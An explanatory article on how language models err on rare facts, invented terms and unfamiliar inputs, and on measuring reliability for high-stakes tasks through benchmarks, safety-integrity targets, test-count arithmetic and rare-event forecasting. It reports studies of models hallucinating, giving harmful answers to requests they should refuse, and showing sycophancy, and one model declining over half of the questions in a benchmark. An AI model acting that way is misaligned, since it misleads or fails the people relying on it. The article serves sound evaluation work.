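# Error rates of language models on rare and out-of-distribution inputs, and their reliability for high-stakes tasks

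## Rare inputs, unfamiliar inputs and the ways of counting errors

A language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by estimating which words are likely to follow a passage. People use language models to answer questions, summarise documents and write software, and for work in medicine, law and finance, where a wrong answer can do serious damage. A model's error rate depends heavily on what people ask it. Models do worse on facts that few documents mention, and they can fail on tasks or wordings unlike those in their training data. An average score is therefore a poor guide to their reliability on such inputs.

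Developers build a model in two main stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. In pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text through the model for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections whenever the model predicts the text badly. This produces a base model, which reproduces the statistical patterns of the text, including many of the facts in it. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, reward responses that people prefer and, in fields such as mathematics and programming, reward answers that a program can confirm as correct. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* that whether a model can answer a factual question depends on how many documents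 about the subject were in its pretraining text.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and its headline score is usually the share the model answers correctly. Suppose 95 of 100 questions are about well-known topics and 5 are about obscure ones. A model that answers 94 of the well-known questions and 1 of the obscure ones correctly scores 95%, even though it gets 80% of the obscure questions wrong. Someone whose work consists mostly of obscure questions would see an error rate closer to 80% than to 5%.

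Differences in wording can produce the same kind of gap. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave models each question in several equivalent wordings and counted a question as reliably answered only if the model got every wording right. On a set of school mathematics problems, four models had accuracies within 2.8 points of one another but differed by up to 11.1 points on this stricter count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "jagged" to describe the general pattern of systems doing well on difficult benchmarks but failing at some basic tasks.

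### Four kinds of unusual input

The plainest case of a rare input is a question about a real fact that few texts mention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a plausible title and a year, but none got either right.

People also ask about things that do not exist, because they misremember a name or start from a false premise. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created such inputs by recombining parts of real names, for example turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". The model Gemma 3 12B placed one of their invented events, a "Delta Air train crash", in North Tarrytown, New York. A *rare input* is an input about something that appeared seldom or never in the model's training data, so the term covers invented things as well as obscure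 facts.

An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data, meaning a different mix of tasks, formats and wordings. Sometimes only the presentation of a familiar task is new. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of how reliably models perform, renames the people or things in a seed question, reorders its clauses or changes its layout, while keeping its logic and difficulty the same. Sometimes the task itself is new, such as operating a program whose screens resemble nothing in the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that systems struggled with unfamiliar interfaces at the start of 2026, and that a pop-up advertisement could derail an entire task. A change of language or professional field can also take an input out of distribution, according to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025).

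Rarity and unfamiliarity often go together, but either can occur alone. A question about an obscure official's birthday has the same form as any other birthday question. Kalai and colleagues prove that base models will err on such facts even when the test questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. But an arithmetic problem in a strange layout may require no rare fact. The remedies also differ, since a document can supply a missing birthday but helps much less with a confusing layout.

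### Proxies for the training data

Outsiders can rarely prove that an input is out of distribution for a commercial model, because they cannot see what the developer trained it on. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, examined 30 models and found that only 9 had enough public information to judge how much their training data overlapped with the test questions. Four of those had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published their own analysis of the overlap. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that none of 13 companies adequately disclosed this overlap. The index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index changed its criteria and added companies in between.

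Even public training data would not always show whether a test question was familiar to a model. A search for the question's exact text misses paraphrases, and Zhang and colleagues point out that overlap is hard to estimate even with access to the training set. A wrong answer does not prove that the question was unfamiliar either. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. They suspect that a weakness of the model contributed more to the errors than any unfamiliarity of the question, because DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, counts letters reliably.

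To be certain that an input is new to a model, researchers have to train the model themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small model trained from scratch on simple stories that should contain no typos. The researchers then added typos to the test stories, one per affected word, and varied the share of words affected. They could be confident that the typos were new to the model, and they could set the size of the shift from the training data. Outside researchers can't do this for large commercial models, so studies of those models rely on proxies.

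One proxy for how rare an input is in training data is a count in a public corpus. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mention the entities in a question and its answer. Jung and Gonen searched Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, for exact matches. They treated a concept with no match as non-existent, one with at most 15 matches as rare and one with at least 500 as common. These counts are imperfect because most models were trained on other data, either instead of Dolma or in addition to it, and because the collection stops in 2023. When Jung and Gonen searched the web for a subset of the concepts they had treated as non-existent, 4.6% appeared to exist, which was too few to change their findings.

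Page views are easier to obtain. Researchers can rank subjects by how often people open their Wikipedia articles, assuming that less has been written about subjects with few readers. This is only roughly true, because technical literature can cover a subject extensively even if few people read its Wikipedia article.

Using events after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, gives a firmer guarantee that an input is new to the model, since the data cannot contain reports of those events. Zhang and colleagues recall that GPT-4 solved all ten programming-contest problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. The guarantee does not carry over to a new model trained on newer text. It also applies only to the specific item, since a new contest problem may closely resemble many old ones.

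Finally, researchers can generate variants of known questions, by hand or by machine. How they select the variants affects the error rate. *Humanity's First Exam* kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed on it, so its failure rates are probably higher than ordinary rewording would produce. A new version of a question may also still be close to the training data. In *VeRA* (2026), the average score of 16 models was practically unchanged on new versions of school mathematics problems, and fell only on new versions of hard competition problems that had circulated widely.

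Invented concepts can stand in for rare ones, which are hard to collect in bulk with known answers. Jung and Gonen compared how often eight models declined to answer about invented, rare and common concepts. The rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.777 with those for rare concepts and 0.306 with those for common ones. This supports using invented terms to study when models decline, but it does not measure what share of answers about real but rare things are wrong.

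### Errors, abstention and confidence

An *error* is a wrong answer. A *hallucination* is a plausible statement by the model that is false or unsupported by the source it should rely on. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as a special case of errors. A misspelt greeting, for example, is an error but not a hallucination, because it asserts nothing false.

*Abstention* means that the model declines to answer or says that it does not know, and *coverage* is the share of questions that it answers. Two models with equal knowledge can differ greatly in both. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a response in line with the reference description for 38.8% of the questions. Gemma hallucinated on 58.7% and Llama on only 30.0%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma fewer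 than 3%. Another model, GPT-oss-20B, declined more than half of the questions, which makes it much less useful.

To abstain sensibly, a system needs a measure of its own confidence, which can be judged in two separate ways. *Calibration* is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Kalai and colleagues illustrate it with weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

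A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence is useless for finding the errors. Another model might give 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one. Its calibration would be very poor if many of its answers were wrong, but its AUROC would be 1, and an operator could remove every error by discarding answers with confidence below 98.5%.

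### One result, three rates

Published error figures use different denominators, often under similar names. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, sort responses into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). If the right figure for the energy content of a fuel is 24.8, for example, then "25" counts as partially correct. They define the hallucination rate as

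$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

One error rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and declines 30. Its coverage is 70%, and its 10 wrong answers are 10% of all the questions, about 14% of those it answered, and 25% of those it did not answer correctly.

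| Rate | Denominator | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | All 100 questions | 10% | How often a question leads to a wrong answer |
| Error rate among answers | The 70 answers given | 14% | How often an answer is wrong |
| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | The 40 questions not answered correctly | 25% | How often the model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer |

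Someone who acts on the model's answers faces a 14% risk that a given answer is wrong. The 25% hallucination rate measures the model's tendency to guess, and the two figures can differ widely. A model that answered all 100 questions and got 99 right would have an error rate of 1% but a hallucination rate of 100%, because it answered the only question it missed instead of declining. Multiplying a published hallucination rate by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly gives the error rate over all questions, which here is 25% of 40%, or 10%.

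Accuracy alone can mislead in the opposite direction. If the model guessed at the 30 questions it had declined and got 6 of them right, its accuracy would rise from 60% to 66%, but its error rate would rise from 10% to 34%. To penalise such guessing, Jackson and colleagues also report an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, as a percentage of all questions. Guessing would lower the model's score from 50 to 32. But a model that declined every question would score 0 and rank fourth among the 36 models they tested.

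Jung and Gonen define "hallucination rate" differently again, as the share of all queries on which the model does not abstain. This definition suits a test in which every subject is invented, so any description of it must be false. Their percentages are not comparable with those from AA-Omniscience.

### What makes a task high-stakes

Whether an error rate is acceptable for a task depends on how much harm one error can do, whether the error can be reversed, how many answers the model gives, and whether anyone checks the output before it takes effect. A wrong drug dose can kill, while a wrong release date for a film does little harm. A clerk can correct a misfiled invoice, but an amputation is permanent. At an error rate of 1%, a model that gives a million answers makes 10,000 mistakes.

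European law uses much the same factors. The AI Act's *Article 7* requires the European Commission, when it adds uses to the list of high-risk systems, to consider criteria that include how widely people use a system, how autonomously it acts, whether a person can override it, how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and how easily someone could correct the outcome. An outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to correct. The rules for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

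A human check reduces the harm from a model's mistakes only if the checker can recognise them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that users trust wrong outputs because the wording is fluent and confident. This problem is worse for rare inputs, such as the specialised terms that fill medicine and law, because people often ask a model about these terms when they lack the expertise to judge the answer, as Jung and Gonen observe.

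## How low an error rate a task needs and how many tests would show it

An operator can calculate a tolerable error rate from the number of questions, the average harm per error and the loss that is acceptable:

$$\text{tolerable error rate} = \frac{\text{accepted loss per day}}{\text{questions per day} \times \text{average harm per error}}$$

A hypothetical service answers 1,000 questions a day, 50 of them rare. Its model gets 1% of the common questions wrong and 20% of the rare ones.

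| | Common questions | Rare questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions a day | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 20% | 1.95% |
| Errors a day | 9.5 | 10 | 19.5 |

The rare questions make up 5% of the traffic and cause slightly more than half of the errors.

Suppose a wrong answer costs $1,000 on average and the operator will accept a loss of $100 a day. At 1,000 answers a day, the tolerable error rate is 100 / (1,000 × 1,000), or 1 in 10,000, which is one wrong answer every ten days. The service gives 19.5 wrong answers a day, 195 times the tolerable number, at an expected cost of $19,500 a day.

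Even if the model never erred on rare questions, its error rate on common ones would have to fall to about 1 in 9,500 to stay within the budget of 0.1 errors a day. If it never erred on common questions, it could get 1 in 500 of the rare ones wrong. An operator who wants every user to face the same risk will hold both kinds of question to 1 in 10,000. Rare questions need a stricter limit if mistakes on them do more harm, for instance because fewer users can recognise those mistakes.

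The average cost also doesn't show how the harm is spread. A thousand errors that cost $1,000 each have the same average cost as 999 harmless errors and one that costs $1 million, but a small company might survive only the first. Engineers usually limit how often deaths and other irreversible harms may happen.

### Targets in safety engineering

IEC 61508, a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical and computer-based safety systems such as emergency shut-downs and railway signals. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) describes a hazard that would kill about one person every 10 years without protection. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lowers this to about one death every 800 years. Engineers choose the factor by comparing the unprotected risk with the risk that society tolerates.

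The standard groups safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Each level has one range for functions that act rarely, stated as the probability of failure per demand (each time the function is called on), and another for functions that act often or continuously, stated as dangerous failures per hour. The first range applies up to one demand a year, according to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The software company itemis lists both sets of ranges, and its per-demand figures are the reciprocals of the risk reduction factors in IEC's overview.

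| Level | Risk reduction factor | Probability of failure per demand (rare demands) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous demands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Reading the wrong column can make a system look far safer than it is. The invented service receives about 42 questions an hour, so the hourly column applies. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per question, it would give about 0.004 wrong answers an hour. If every wrong answer counted as a dangerous failure, that would be about 400 times more than even SIL 1 allows. The wrong column would put the service on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4.

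Some published summaries confuse failures per demand with failures per hour. Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ Frequently Asked Questions* prints the per-demand ranges under the heading "per hour", which makes SIL 4 look 10,000 times laxer than it is. HSE's guidance gives 10⁻⁶ as the lowest failure probability anyone may claim for a SIL 4 function with rare demands, although the published range stops at 10⁻⁵. The standard itself puts the two units in separate tables. The contents list in IEC's preview has one for rare demands only, and an IEC text reposted in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* describes another for failures per hour. These figures come from the second edition, which a third should replace in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

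Aviation counts failures per flight hour, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *AC 25.1309-1B* covers how to calculate this average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours in its table of engineering norms. Regulators allow less harmful failures more often. European rules for vertical take-off aircraft allow one minor failure per thousand flight hours, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

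Engineers expect people to be much less reliable. HSE's guidance assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about once in 10 demands, and at best once in 100. Even at the best rate, a single human check would cut the hypothetical service's errors by a factor of only 100, and the service needs a factor of 195.

A language model cannot qualify for an integrity level through a low error rate alone. According to itemis, the numerical ranges apply to random hardware failures, such as a part wearing out. Mistakes in a specification or in software recur whenever the same conditions do, so the standard adds requirements for how engineers develop the system. A model's wrong answers are more like software faults than hardware failures, since they come from its training rather than from wear. IEC's overview cites a study of 34 incidents involving control systems,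 in which a faulty specification was the main cause of 44%.

### Errors over many steps

Some tasks consist of many steps, each of which has to be right. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and a task has 50 steps, the chance of finishing without an error is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

so about 39% of such tasks contain at least one error. To get through 99% of them without one, the model would need an error rate of about 1 in 5,000 per step.

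This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, but they may cluster in a few difficult tasks. With the same 1% error rate per step, the share of tasks without errors could be anywhere from 50% to 99%. It would be 50% if no task contained more than one error, and 99% if 1% of tasks went wrong at every step and the rest were flawless. The calculation also does not account for the possibility that a model may correct its mistakes, or that an early mistake may spoil the later steps.

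Clustered errors make success more likely when every step has to succeed, but less likely when one component backs up another. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if their lapses were independent, and 10% if they overlooked the same errors. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions, often failed together when they ran on the same model. Multiplying their failure rates would therefore overstate the combined system's reliability.

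### How many error-free tests a claim needs

Suppose a tester asks *n* questions and the model answers all of them correctly. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants enough questions to make this chance 5% or less:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The last step uses ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so about 3/*p* error-free trials support an error rate below *p* with 95% confidence. This means a model with an error rate of *p* or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. A model that passes is not necessarily 95% likely to have an error rate below *p*, because that probability also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test.

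Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 error in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free answers. If the model makes one error during the test, the number rises to about 47,000. Even a perfect score on the 6,000 questions of AA-Omniscience would only support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 2,000. Showing that a model is bad takes far fewer questions. In the invented service, 14 rare questions give a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one error, because the chance of answering all 14 correctly is 0.8¹⁴, or about 0.04.

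The test questions also have to be the kind the claim is about. Of 30,000 ordinary questions to the invented service, only about 1,500 would be rare, and answering all of those correctly would support only an error rate below 1 in 500 on rare questions. Getting 30,000 rare questions from ordinary traffic would take 600,000 questions, or 600 days' worth. Someone would also have to know the correct answers to all 30,000, on subjects that few documents discuss.

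The rule assumes that testers draw questions at random from actual use and that the system stays the same. Pan and colleagues call for retesting the affected parts whenever an operator changes the model, the prompt or a tool. A developer may well release a new model before the 600 days are up, and the old results would not apply to it.

### Rates that testing cannot reach

By the same rule, supporting a claim of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 34 years.

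Two papers from 1993 argued that no ordinary amount of testing can establish such rates for software. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered a tester whose only evidence is the test itself. If the system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the tester can give it only about an even chance of surviving another 1,000. A claim about a period much longer than the test must therefore rest on other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, which they doubted could be strong enough.

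Ricky Butler and George Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that developers can't avoid impractical tests by having several teams write separate versions of a program and letting the system act on the majority's output. The combined failure rate would be tiny if the versions failed independently, but confirming independence at such low rates would take tests as impractical as the original ones.

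The invented service's target of 1 in 10,000 is far from this region. The problem returns when a model handles so many questions that very rare failures matter. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a severe failure that is likely on only one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred.

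### Testing where failures are likely

Testers can get more out of a fixed number of questions by asking more of the rare ones. A random sample of 1,000 questions to the invented service contains about 50 rare ones, which would give an error rate on them of 20% with a margin of about 11 percentage points either way. With 500 rare and 500 common questions, the margin on the rare ones shrinks to 3.5 points. To recover the overall error rate, the tester weights each group by its share of real traffic:

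$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 1.95\%$$

Oversampling requires the tester to know which questions are rare and how common they are in use. If rare questions made up 10% of the traffic instead of 5%, the overall error rate would be 2.9%. A claim about rare questions also still needs 30,000 error-free answers, though oversampling lets the tester collect them without sifting through 600,000 questions from ordinary use.

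*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes an automatic version for benchmarks on which models rarely fail. A small number of trial runs shows which kinds of question tend to cause errors, an algorithm shifts the sampling towards them, and the final calculation weights each result to correct for the shift. This is a form of importance sampling, and it can fail for the rarest failures. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), a search over inputs often finds none that trigger the rarest outputs, and the resulting estimate is zero, which an operator could easily mistake for evidence that the model never produces them.

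A model's answers also vary between attempts, so a question it usually answers safely may occasionally produce a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 requests that they should refuse. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 responses per request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes could inflate the 74.0% figure. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to about 63% of requests even if Llama never gave a harmful answer.

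Drawing 10,000 responses to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers. They alter the model's internal activity to make failures more common, draw answers from the altered version and then correct for the change:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here *k* is the number of answers, *p*(*xᵢ*) and *q*(*xᵢ*) are the probabilities that the original and the altered model give answer *xᵢ*, and *h*(*xᵢ*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the original model fails in one particular way once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model once in 10, then 500 answers from the altered model contain about 50 failures. Each counts as 1/1,000 of a failure, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. The original model would most likely not fail in 500 attempts.

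Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. When they also estimated hallucination rates on 20 leading questions for each of two models, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. The gain was larger for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because it was rarer than hallucination on these questions. The method needs access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which developers of most leading commercial models do not release. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the altered model. They repeatedly shift effort towards half-written answers that seem likely to end in the rare event, but still rely on the model's internal activity to identify those answers.

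A precise estimate for one question may be a poor guide to the same question worded differently. When Angell and colleagues had each harmful request paraphrased 25 times, without trying to trick the model, the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several factors of ten. In one case, the worst of the 25 paraphrases raised it from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. If many users phrased the request in their own way, one would eventually use a similar wording.

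The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only a model's responses, so it also works on commercial models. It splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If 10% of prompts produce a fairly long response, 10% of those produce a very long one, and the same happens at two further levels, the final event has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. At each level, the search starts from the prompts that reached the previous level, so a few hundred evaluations can be enough. However, the prompts come from a mathematical construction rather than from users, and the estimates varied substantially with the construction, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as failure rates in actual use.

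*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes tests that imitate the conversations a model will have after release. These tests predicted the frequency of disallowed content better than a set of deliberately challenging prompts did in 6 of 9 categories. But each simulated conversation is still only one trial, and Eshra and colleagues note that this approach also loses precision when events are rare enough.

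### Forecasting the worst question

A test can also contain information about failures that did not occur in it, if some questions came closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast the worst question among many from a test with few. For each question *x*, they measure the probability *p*(*x*) that the model's answer shows an undesired behaviour. They then convert it to a score that rises with the probability:

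$$\psi(x) = -\ln(-\ln p(x))$$

Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of questions with a score above *ψ*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, says that the highest of many scores tends to follow one of three distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with the regular way in which models improve as training grows. With location *μ* and spread *β*, a Gumbel distribution has

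$$S(\psi) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}\right) \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

for high scores, because 1 − *e*^(−ε) is close to ε when ε is small. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx -\frac{\psi}{\beta} + \frac{\mu}{\beta} = a\psi + b$$

The slope *a* is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To extend it to *n* questions, let *Q* be the score that one question in *n* exceeds, so that *S*(*Q*) = 1/*n*. Then

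$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = aQ + b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad -\ln n = aQ + b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

and the forecast probability for the worst question is exp(−*e*^(−*Q*)). The formula in Jones and colleagues' paper has ln *n* − *b* in place of ln *n* + *b*, which appears to be a sign slip. Schwarzer and Niekum give the version derived here.

An invented example shows how much the sign matters. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, one question in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. These chances have scores of −1.93 and −1.53, and the line through the two points has *a* ≈ −5.68 and *b* ≈ −15.58. For 100,000 questions, ln *n* is 11.51, so *Q* is about −0.72. The worst question then has about a 13% chance of producing the behaviour, whereas the printed formula would give 99%.

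Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information, using 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. In 72% of cases, the forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true probability. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal fit, which extrapolates from all the scores rather than only the highest. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

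Some of the misses were very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, then the other 28% must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Forecasts improved with more test questions. When 900 questions were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

Many questions that each have a small chance of failure can together make at least one failure likely, sometimes adding more risk than the worst question does. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the probability of any failure across all the questions. From 1,000 test questions, those forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the log-normal fit.

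All of this assumes that the test questions and the questions in later use come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum distinguish two ways the forecast can fail. The scores may stop following a straight line beyond the range of the test, or actual use may include a rare kind of question that the test lacked. In the invented service, a kind of question that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the traffic would appear about once every ten days, but a test with 1,000 questions would have a 90% chance of missing it. If the model's scores on common questions barely predict its scores on that kind, no method that uses only common questions can forecast the failure.

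The forecast was also too low for all eleven models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested on toxic prompts from a collection of real user conversations. In one example, which they picked because the error was large, the forecast for Qwen3-0.6B was too low by a factor of about 60. They propose training the model itself until the line fits. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60.

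Angell and colleagues had more success when they forecast the worst request in one part of their data from another part. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request had versions in both parts. The test showed that the forecast carries over to new wordings of known requests, but not how well it would work on new kinds of request.

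## Measured error rates on rare facts and invented terms

The invented service's 20% error rate on rare questions is an assumption. Researchers have measured such rates for real models, but the results depend heavily on how each benchmark selects its questions.

### Difficult facts from authoritative sources

AA-Omniscience tests what models can recall without documents or tools. Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 extract facts from official documentation and other authoritative publications on 42 topics, from taxation to medicine. One question is what type of error JavaScript throws when a program uses the delete operator on "super.prop". GPT-5 rewrote or discarded ambiguous questions, and trial runs on models from many developers ensured that the final set was hard. Each model is instructed that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, and another model grades the responses.

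The benchmark has three metrics. One is the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. With *c* correct and *i* incorrect answers to *N* questions, the other two are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{N} \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{N}$$

Subtracting the net score from the accuracy in percent gives the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly.

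In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original 6,000 questions with a set of 3,000. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed questions that models had largely mastered and the 600 it had published. It also corrected faulty questions and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, although the models have not changed.

The model in the earlier example got 60 of 100 questions right, got 10 wrong and declined 30. If the tester removes 30 of the questions the model got right, its accuracy falls from 60% to 43% and its error rate rises from 10% to 14%. Its hallucination rate stays at 25%, because that rate is calculated only from the questions the model got wrong or declined.

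Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore answers about 12% of all questions wrongly and declines or only partly answers the other 9%, so about one in eight of its answers is wrong. Of the 21% of questions it misses, it answers about 57% wrongly, though this share could be anywhere from 51% to 63% because the published scores are rounded.

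OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), so it must also miss at least 21% of the questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, run at medium effort (a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers), has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It is no more accurate than Fable, so it answers between 0.8% and 4% of all questions incorrectly.

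These figures are much better than those from the benchmark's launch in November 2025, when Jackson and colleagues found that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort), 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
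| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 (revised questions) | 79% | 57% | 12% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus, but it gives far fewer wrong answers because it answers far more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that when OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the hallucination rate on the original questions fell from 92% to 51% without a loss of accuracy.

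A model that answers few questions correctly can still have a low hallucination rate if it declines to answer nearly all the rest. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate in the current ranking, at 8%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at launch, 26%, but its wrong answers outnumbered its right ones by 22 to 16. A user who saw only the hallucination rate might have trusted answers that were more likely to be wrong than right. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving such models search tools, so that they can look up an answer when they would otherwise decline to give one.

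In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, which is too lenient when mistakes do serious harm. Suppose a cautious model has an accuracy of 55% and a hallucination rate of 4%. It answers about 2% of the questions wrongly, so its net score is 53, well below Fable's 67. But the cautious model is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. At the invented service's cost of $1,000 per error, Fable would be the better choice only if each right answer were worth more than about $425. Jackson and colleagues consider halving the penalty in a future version, which would make the score even less suitable for high-stakes tasks.

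These rates don't measure how often models err on rare facts in general, because the questions were chosen to be hard and the trial runs favoured facts that models got wrong. A random sample of equally obscure facts would include more that models know. However, every fact comes from an authoritative publication, often freely available online, and many rare facts in ordinary use are less well documented. Strict grading also adds some errors. For example, the grader is told to mark "1.5" as incorrect when the right software version is "1.5.0". With 3,000 questions, chance alone moves a 12% error rate by only about one percentage point either way, so the choice of questions is the larger source of uncertainty.

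If the invented service's rare questions resembled these, Fable 5.2 would answer 6 of the 50 wrongly each day instead of 10. Gemini 4 Carbon would answer between 0.4 and 2 wrongly, but would leave at least about 10 without a full answer. Both models would exceed the service's budget of 0.1 errors a day.

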